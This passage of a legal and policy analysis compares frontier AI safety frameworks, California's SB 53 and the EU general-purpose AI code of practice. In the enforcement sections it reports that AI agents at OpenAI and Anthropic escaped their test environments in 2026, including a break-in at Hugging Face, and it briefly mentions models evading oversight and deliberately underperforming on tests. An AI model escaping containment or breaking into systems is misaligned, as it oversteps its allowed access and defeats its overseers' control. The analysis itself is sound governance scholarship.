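| **Who accepts the risk** | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the trust too, if the case leans heavily on rivals' models | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "governance function" |
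| **Who changes the text** | The board, after consulting the trust | The chief executive or a delegate, after the group's advice | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes |
| **Whether rivals' conduct matters** | Yes, for some promises to delay | Yes, under three conditions | Yes, as one factor in judging a release |

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic's safeguards fell behind its models, it would have to stop training or deploying them. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the safety levels required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

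On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment. It now describes stricter measures as recommendations for the industry and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave a mixture of technical and political reasons. Its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but passing those tests didn't show that they were dangerous either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

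Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but policy had instead moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for more advanced models looked impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

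In public, Anthropic put more weight on competition. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In a statement to Business Insider, the company mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

The technical reason is a good reason to change how Anthropic measures danger. If a test can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, the company needs a better test or should rely on a written argument that others can examine. It is a weaker reason to drop the pause, because uncertainty about a model's danger usually calls for caution, and Anthropic itself had applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. The case for removing the pause therefore rests mainly on competition and politics.

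The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the revision as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic but did not work there when it made the commitments, considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. In its defence, Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. People who had relied on the promise to pause might reasonably answer that Anthropic had publicised it far more than the warning.

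Anthropic also removed the promise before it had put the company at any disadvantage. The company writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful developers carry on, "has not yet arisen", so nobody knows whether it would have kept the promise under pressure.

#### The smaller revisions

Anthropic publishes a reason for every revision of its policy, which makes the policy the best available record for testing why non-binding rules change. The table draws on the policy's changelog and the version history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026).

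| Date | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with an argument that a model is far enough from a threshold; allows six months between full assessments instead of three | Mostly looser |
| March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| May 2025 | Stops requiring protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders at the current safety level | Looser |
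| February 2026 | Removes the unilateral pause; adds Risk Reports and public goals | Looser on conduct, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for AI research; later lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for AI research; requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction | Mixed |

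Several of these look like the technical learning that the design explanation predicts. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and that the three-month deadline made staff test frequently when they could have been improving their methods. It then extended the deadline to six months. A law with a three-month deadline would have made the delay an offence and encouraged hurried tests. But a critic would also expect a company to relax a deadline just after missing it.

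The July 2026 change is similarly hard to classify. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to a factor of 4 a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the usual factor of 9. Anthropic decided that this would not cross its threshold, because progress would be steady rather than accelerating. That makes sense if the aim is to catch the start of a runaway process. It also means AI could more than double the speed of research without triggering the threshold's duties, such as outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report.

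In May 2025 Anthropic first put this level of safeguards into effect, and in the same month it stopped requiring them to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people misusing a model, not an employee stealing it. The argument may be correct, but the timing suggests that the difficulty of meeting the old standard also played a part. Anthropic has also made some of its rules stricter, which counts against the idea that it revises them only to escape its promises. However, the stricter changes mostly concern reports and reviews, while the looser ones concern what the company has to do.

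### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI had written its rivals into its framework ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The clause applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may lower its own requirements, but only if it:

1. judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
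2. publicly acknowledges the change;
3. keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The case for the clause is that safeguards achieve little when users can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's model will explain how to make a pathogen, a terrorist whom OpenAI blocks can switch to that model. OpenAI presents the third condition as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

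The conditions would slow such a race but might not prevent it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stop 50%. The third condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 60%, and another developer with the same clause could do the same by comparing itself with that rival. Both would still be above the rival's level, but the rival would have lowered the standard for both. Much would depend on how honestly each developer judged the first condition, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

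Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The contrast is real but somewhat exaggerated, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds any. A model rated High with very good safeguards might have been allowed under both.

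OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revision, promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to models that misbehave during internal use. But the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance that OpenAI had to reach, so the post concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right about the text, because the central requirement is to "sufficiently minimise" risk and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

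### Amendment or retreat

Meyer's theory allows for a leader that openly departs from a soft rule in the hope that others will adopt its new version. Anthropic was certainly open, and it had led before. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first one. (Google DeepMind dates its own first version to May 2024, eight months later.)

But Anthropic wants other developers to adopt the stricter measures that it now only recommends, not to copy its decision to stop promising a pause. Other companies had copied the general form of its policy, but Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, the most expensive part, because it didn't expect them to match it. It weakened its policy under competitive pressure, though it did so publicly and offered to restore the promise.

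The offer is in an appendix with commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at the frontier can make such a case, it will match their precautions and delay if necessary. Anthropic does not commit to delay when several companies are close together and one is careless, the situation that most resembles a race. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

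These conditional promises are a sensible answer to the fear of slowing down first, but they require someone to establish what the other companies are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and a company in doubt has a commercial reason to assume the worst about its rivals. An outside body with access to every developer could settle the question. The promise to delay therefore depends on delegated checking that does not yet exist.

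Other companies probably did not follow either revision. Google DeepMind updated its framework two months after Anthropic's rewrite, but the changes it listed include lower thresholds and stronger security. OpenAI still promises in its framework to halt development at the Critical level. As written, OpenAI's rule is now the firmer one, although OpenAI says it expects to revise the framework before any model reaches that level.

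All three companies do take rivals' conduct into account in their texts. Google DeepMind says the added risk of a release is probably low "if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations", and it recommends its highest security level only on the understanding that the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI here, but it didn't cite OpenAI's clause. All three companies also face the same competition, which would produce similar clauses even if none of them had followed another.

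The retreat doesn't fit the cover explanation very well either. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That option would have appealed to a company that mainly wanted to look serious. Anthropic also argues that the best way to apply its recommendations is for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments, possibly under national regulation. A developer that fears slowing down alone should want this. Anthropic thus treats expert judgement and legal force as belonging together, contrary to the design explanation.

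### What outside evaluators can do

Developers promised outside testing before most of the frameworks existed. Around the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from the following April that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. A month after that report, the British government announced the Seoul commitments, under which companies need only explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part.

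METR's case shows that an expert body can have much influence over the idea of a rule without any authority to apply it. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing the kind of policy that Anthropic then adopted. But none of the three frameworks gives METR, or any other named evaluator, the right to test a model or stop a release.

OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Its advisory group may also ask independent experts for their opinion, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish what they say. Google DeepMind involves outside experts "as needed".

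Anthropic's rules are much more detailed. Its reviewers must understand how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, and they cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. They receive a nearly unredacted Risk Report. Anthropic asks them to publish their assessment within 30 days, and they are free to criticize the company and write anything else they like, except confidential details.

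The White House accord has no such provisions on competence and independence. Anthropic's rule on financial interests, if read strictly, might exclude Accenture, the company's business partner and first choice of evaluator.

However, Anthropic has to commission a review only if one of its models has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. In February 2026 the company said that its models did not yet require a review and that it was running trials. Since April the trust has been able to demand a review in other cases. Anthropic also plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures, but that check won't cover whether the procedures made anyone safer.

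Rost's demanding standard for accountability requires that outsiders be able to see what a company does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences if the answer is inadequate. Anthropic's reviews could satisfy the first condition and part of the second. No framework satisfies the third, because an evaluator who finds a serious problem can only report it, and managers can still release the model.

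### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give company safety frameworks some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers still choose most of what their frameworks contain. GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for both laws, so a voluntary practice became binding law within about two years.

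SB 53 is strong evidence against the view that legal force would freeze the technical detail. A developer can revise its framework under the law if it publishes the new version and its reasons, much as under the Seoul commitments. The law was already in force when Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and did not prevent the change.

That also shows how limited the legal duty is, because a developer that wants to release a model its framework forbids can rewrite the framework first. It has to do so publicly, which may embarrass it and alert regulators, but the law does not set a level of safety that models must meet. Cofone warns that companies end up writing the standard for judging their own systems, and the law has them do so by design.

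After the laws made published promises enforceable, OpenAI split its commitments between two documents. On 28 May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and it kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Keeping two documents lets a company put its more ambitious promises in the one those laws may not cover, although it could still face a deception claim if it misdescribed its conduct there.

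In some ways the legal document is stricter. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the legal document starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference. OpenAI had removed a similar risk, persuasion, from its voluntary framework in 2025. Legislators and regulators can evidently widen the range of risks a company has to consider without writing any tests themselves.

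The legal document is weaker on what OpenAI must do about those risks. It describes nearly the same top levels of biological and cyber capability as the voluntary framework, but does not explicitly tell OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches them. It has no levels for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It says OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, which hardly binds the company. Careful drafting by lawyers could explain all of this, and OpenAI may well behave the same under both texts, but a regulator can enforce only what the company wrote.

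The framework's scope could matter as much as its wording. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The Hugging Face break-in came less than two months after OpenAI published the framework. Whether the break-in could count as a breach may depend on whether the framework covered the test involved, and OpenAI itself set the framework's scope.

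## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers directly, and experts have written a voluntary code that describes one way to meet those duties.

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 53 requires every provider of such a model to document it and adopt a policy on copyright. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. These providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty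 AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which leaves out the United States and China, finds that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

Legislators added general-purpose AI to the Act late in the negotiations and left the provisions on it vague, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Article 56 provides for a code of practice to fill in the detail. Legislators chose a code because formal standards would have taken too long to write. Article 55 lets companies rely on the code only until a formal standard exists. The need for speed fits the design explanation, but legislators used the code to explain binding duties, not to replace them.

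The European Commission appointed 13 experts to lead the drafting, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The experts started in September 2024 and missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The Commission published the final version on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

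### What a signature changes

Companies must meet their duties under the EU AI Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which involves less paperwork and gives them more legal certainty than other methods. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

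A company that doesn't sign the code must show that its own methods meet the Act's requirements equally well. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, expect this to take extensive work. Suppose a signatory has outside evaluators test whether a model can help build biological weapons, as the code describes. A non-signatory that used only its own staff would have to convince the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that its tests were as good.

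Signing the code doesn't guarantee protection from enforcement. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory followed the code and still broke the law, although it would be awkward to punish a company for using a method the Commission had endorsed.

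The Commission can also give the code general validity through an implementing act, a binding regulation that needs no new vote in the European Parliament. Oueslati and Nemitz, a former Commission official, argue that the Commission could do this even if the companies refused to sign. The code's voluntary status is thus partly the Commission's choice. President Trump's order on model testing, by contrast, cannot, under its own terms, be used as a basis for compulsory approval.

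### From "undue delay" to five days

The duty to report serious incidents shows what the experts added. Article 55 requires providers to report "without undue delay" and gives no number of days. Under the code, the time allowed for a first report depends on the harm in which the model was involved:

| Harm | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
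| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report must cover what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and how the company is responding. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report analysing the cause within 60 days of resolving the incident.

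For example, suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its model has broken into another company's servers. Its first report is due by 6 March. If it sends the report that day, an update is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. Under the Act alone, the developer and the AI Office could disagree about whether a first report on 20 March was late.

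These deadlines make the duty much easier to enforce, but setting them required little expertise in AI. Article 73 of the Act already sets deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for reporting incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The experts used the same numbers for general-purpose models and added a five-day deadline for security breaches. Parliament could have done this itself, so the vague wording in Article 55 probably reflects hurried legislation more than uncertainty about the technology.

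#### Testing by outsiders

The rules on testing required more technical knowledge. Under the code, evaluators must try at least as hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse it would. The code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Companies must also send the AI Office at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test, so that officials can read the model's answers as well as the company's summary.

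Independent outsiders must also test the model unless it is no more dangerous than one already found to be safe, or the company searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. A public call that stays open for 20 business days can count as a search. The second exception is reasonable while few people can do this work, but a company may also fail to find evaluators because it offers poor terms. Without outside testing, it would have to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

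Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. Evaluators must also have relevant expertise and secure systems. The White House accord lacks rules of this kind. Five signatories of the code's safety chapter, or their parent companies, later signed the accord or joined in carrying it out. The experts had settled on their rules more than a year before the accord, so auditing was evidently not too new for rules on independence.

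The code is less precise about how much access outside evaluators get. They should receive "adequate" access, which may include a version of the model without its safeguards, but they and the company have to work out what is adequate.

#### Risks the company defines as acceptable

The developer still makes the most important decision, which is how much risk to accept. Each signatory sets its own risk levels, explains which it considers acceptable, and promises to proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The companies' existing safety frameworks are similar, and their thresholds differ widely.

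The AI Office sees much more than the public does. A signatory must give the Office its full framework within five business days of approving it, and a detailed report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must include the conditions under which the company's safety argument would no longer hold. Officials can question the argument, but they have no common limit to judge it against.

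The code therefore passes only part of Cofone's test. A regulator can judge a provider's reporting against the code's deadlines, but for the acceptable level of risk it has only the provider's own choices to judge by. *Regulating AI Agents* likewise finds that the code gives providers considerable discretion over how to comply.

*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, found strong disagreement with relying on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes. The wording of the question may have encouraged that answer by labelling these tools self-regulation. That label fits the code's risk thresholds better than its reporting deadlines.

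### Keeping the code up to date

The code handles technical change partly by requiring the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond current best practice. If researchers find a better way to detect a model that deliberately underperforms on tests, signatories should use it without waiting for a new edition. The drafters didn't need a non-binding text for this, since Article 55 of the AI Act, which is binding, also refers to the state of the art.

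In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs said they wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year cycle is slow for a field where tests can go out of date within months. In September 2026 the Commission's website still gave July 2025 as the code's publication date and listed no later edition. The main advantage claimed for leaving technical detail outside the law is that it can be revised easily, but the Commission has so far made little visible use of this.

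The chairs were also worried about the Act's training threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations, above which the law presumes systemic risk. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, which it already had the power to do, so a binding law can evidently contain a technical number that officials may change.

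### How the drafts changed

The chapter went through three public drafts, and the most controversial changes were to its treatment of discrimination and threats to democracy. The journalist David Meyer (2025) compared the drafts in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. The last row of the table comes from the final text.

| Version | Threats to democracy | Large-scale discrimination |
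|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Companies must treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk | A systemic risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Drops disinformation by name but keeps large-scale manipulation, such as election interference | A systemic risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Lists risks to democratic processes only "for potential consideration" | Only "for potential consideration" |
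| Final text, July 2025 | Companies must assess harmful manipulation and consider other risks to democratic processes | Companies must consider it, then decide whether it is a systemic risk for their model |

The third draft was the weakest on these points. The final text restored some of what that draft had removed, but it did not put discrimination back on the list of risks that every signatory must assess in full. That list now has four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

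The copyright rules also became looser. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a promise to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk. The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final text, but the count is a poor measure of their strength because one commitment can contain several duties.

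#### The legal argument for a shorter list

In March 2025, current and former lawmakers who had worked on the Act wrote in protest that it required assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that making this optional "was never the intention". Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, met the AI Office's experts and was optimistic afterwards that they would reverse the changes. Schaake told Meyer that the drafters looked forward to working with everyone involved on the final version, but she did not defend the third draft's wording.

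The shorter list could be defended on legal grounds. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Discrimination may not qualify, because even a simple program can discriminate against job applicants, whereas far fewer models can help design a pathogen. The code can't add duties to the Act, and the chairs later mentioned "challenging legal constraints". But the definition expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and a model that millions of people use could spread a bias much further than a simple program could. The people who negotiated the definition thought it covered discrimination.

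#### Companies' influence on the drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, investigated the drafting with another campaign group, LobbyControl. Their best evidence is two confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk. The third draft of the code made that change. The papers suggest that the companies coordinated, but they don't prove that lobbying changed the text, since the drafters could have made the same change because of the legal definition.

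The investigation also found that model developers had much better access than other participants. The chairs invited them to special workshops, and nearly half the invited companies were American. About 350 other organisations attended larger meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and could react to other people's comments only with emojis. Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

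A Commission spokesperson told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), which lists the provider workshops separately from the working groups. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. That may be true, but being outnumbered matters less when developers meet the drafters separately.

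Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, which is a good reason for separate workshops. It doesn't justify giving a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest version of the text, as Nemitz and Oueslati say the Commission did in June 2025.

One argument is that companies could use the threat of not signing the code as leverage. The Commission wanted signatures to show that its rules did not hold back innovation, and it suggested a grace period in private meetings with developers, according to an interview in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU’s Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*. Companies also lobby against binding rules, but they can't threaten to opt out of them. The Commission's need for signatures gave companies extra influence over what the experts wrote, a drawback of voluntary codes that the design explanation leaves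 out.

The companies didn't get everything they wanted. In December 2024, Heiber and Torres (2024) of the US Chamber of Commerce complained that the first draft went beyond the Act. The American government also objected to the code in a letter to the Commission the following spring. On the day the final text was published, the industry association CCIA Europe still called it a "disproportionate burden" (*AI Act*, 2025). The chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" but described the safety chapter as the best framework of its kind in the world. Both sides had an interest in their verdicts, but the industry's continued opposition suggests that the final code still placed some demands on companies.

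### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Aleph Alpha from Germany and Cohere from Canada. No major Chinese developer was on the list, although any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has the same duties under the Act.

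Meta announced in February 2025, months before the experts finished the code, that it would not sign, and it confirmed this after they published the final text. Its public reason was that the code went further than the Act. Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper, so it did object to specific content. But because it decided before seeing the final text, it may also have had political reasons. Nemitz and Oueslati suggest that some American companies refused in order to show support for their government.

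xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported the safety rules but considered the copyright provisions an overreach. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

These choices weaken the simplest version of the cover explanation, in which companies sign whatever makes them look responsible. Meta accepted public criticism and a heavier burden of proof to avoid signing, and xAI accepted some of that burden, which suggests that signing would have had real consequences.

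The signatures are weaker evidence that the code changed anyone's behaviour. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so much of the safety chapter described work they already did in some form. Reporting to a regulator was the larger change. Google had expressed doubts about signing but signed after the text became looser, perhaps because it got the changes it needed or perhaps because it had never intended to refuse.

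### Missing standards for high-risk systems

The Act relies on experts in a more traditional way for high-risk AI systems, which include software used in hiring, education, public benefits and policing. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that European product safety law usually sets general requirements and leaves the details to standards bodies, such as the European Committee for Standardization. A company that follows one of the resulting "harmonised standards" is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following the code of practice doesn't bring that presumption.

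The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. Because of the delay, the Commission proposed postponing the application of parts of the Act to 2027 and 2028, according to Cofone's article in Just Security.

There is a good case that the experts simply needed more time. Someone has to decide how often a fraud detection system may wrongly accuse people, and the right answer may differ for an exam marking system. The experts also had to write standards for many industries, while the code's safety chapter applied to only a handful of companies. Applying the rules on time would have left thousands of businesses guessing what their systems had to do.

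But late standards did not make a delay inevitable. The code was also late, yet the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. Article 41 also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards bodies don't deliver the standards. It could have started with the most harmful uses, such as systems that decide who gets welfare payments. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Cofone describes, a tax authority that used a risk-scoring algorithm wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud.

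Anyone who wants the duties to apply later therefore has a reason to delay the standards, which industry representatives help to write. This doesn't prove that anyone deliberately delayed them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026) reports claims by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the Commission's wider package of changes to digital law reflects the messages of large technology companies. Even if they are right, the experts may have fallen behind for ordinary reasons, and lobbying may then have persuaded the Commission to take advantage of the delay.

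The comparison suggests that the date when duties begin matters more than the kind of expert body. If that date is fixed and the experts are late, companies have to interpret the law for themselves, as Cofone warns. Tying the date to the standards gives companies more time but leaves the public without protection in the meantime. Legislators could reduce both problems by including a simple minimum requirement in the statute, such as a duty to publish error rates, until the standards are ready.

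### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

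The European Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to any provider with turnover below €500 million, including a start-up with almost no sales. A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. American companies face no comparable fine for breaking the White House accord.

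The first major cases will probably concern the AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called a meeting of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. On the panel's advice, the office asked both companies about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bengio, who helped to write the detail in the code, sits on the panel and so has also had a part in checking compliance.

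The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

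#### Whether the Act covers tests

The companies may have a strong legal defence, because the Act exempts some research and development done before a product reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to models still being tested.

A Commission official gave Punto Informatico a narrower reading of the exemption. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This reading would let the Commission act after an escape, but it makes it hard to fault a developer under the Act for building a weak test environment, because precautions have to be taken before the escape and the developer's duties would begin only after it. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested a broader theory, under which the incidents could count as failures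 to assess risk during internal research.

The code supports the broader theory. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to isolate models so they can't copy themselves out. They also agree to report serious cyberattacks involving their models within five days. OpenAI and Anthropic signed. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, so if a court decides the exemption covers these tests, the Commission couldn't fine either company merely for breaking the code.

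Timing could cause another dispute, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when the duties applied to new models but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The Commission's lawyers may have to rely on what the companies did, or failed to do, after 2 August.

The Anthropic case also illustrates a risk of outside testing. KultureGeek reports that Claude reached the real internet because Irregular, a company that tested the model for Anthropic, had misconfigured the test environment. Outside evaluators need competent security as well as independence, and the code requires both.

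#### Staff and politics

The AI Office needs specialists who can judge the companies' answers. Without enough of them, it may end up accepting the companies' own explanations despite its legal powers. In July 2025 the chairs asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team working on the Act to 200. They noted that Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce, had recruited top specialists through higher pay and faster hiring. They also worried that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow the newest developments in AI.

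Political pressure could have the same effect. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites the policy writer Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. If the Commission drops the cases for diplomatic reasons, the Act's binding form will have mattered less than it appeared to.

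### How well the gloss theory fits

Guzman and Meyer's theory of non-binding interpretations of binding rules describes the code's legal position well. Article 55 is binding but vague, and the code gives companies and officials an idea of what to expect from it without binding anyone. The code also influences companies that never signed it, because the Commission will naturally compare their methods with the code's. Nemitz and Oueslati expect American courts to make a similar comparison when they decide whether a developer took reasonable care, though no court there has to follow a European code.

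The theory explains less about why the EU used a non-binding code, because the EU, unlike a group of states, doesn't need the consent of those it binds. Its legislators could have written the deadlines into Article 55 or told the Commission to adopt binding technical rules from the start, but they were short of time.

Developers also had a different role from that of states before an international tribunal. They commented on every draft of the code in special workshops, and the Commission needed their signatures. A state argues its case before a tribunal but doesn't help write the judgment or choose whether to sign it. The code is therefore partly an interpretation of the law and partly a negotiated agreement, and Guzman and Meyer's account of tribunals covers only the interpretation.

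One of their examples, the General Assembly resolution that reinterpreted the Refugee Convention, does resemble the code. A non-binding interpretation can weaken a law as well as fill in its details, and the lawmakers who protested about the code's third draft made much the same complaint as the resolution's critics, that someone was narrowing a binding text without going through the people entitled to change it.

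The EU's Court of Justice can decide what Article 55 of the AI Act requires and how far the research exemption reaches, and its rulings will bind the Commission and the companies whatever the code says. If OpenAI or Anthropic challenges a fine, the judges may replace the experts' reading of the Act with their own. Many international rules have no such court, so a committee's reading may remain the best available for decades.

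## Declarations and codes between governments

Outside the EU, governments have no shared legislature to regulate AI and no common court to enforce its rules. They have relied mainly on joint declarations, the kind of agreement between states that Guzman and Meyer set out to explain.

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They agreed to keep meeting and to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. In Seoul the following May, ten countries and the EU promised closer cooperation between their AI safety institutes. In a separate text there, AI companies made much more definite commitments than the governments did.

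The G7, a group of seven large democracies, had taken a different approach in October 2023 with its Hiroshima code of conduct. The code lists 11 actions that companies are supposed to take, such as testing models for risks and reporting their limitations, so the governments promised very little about their own conduct.

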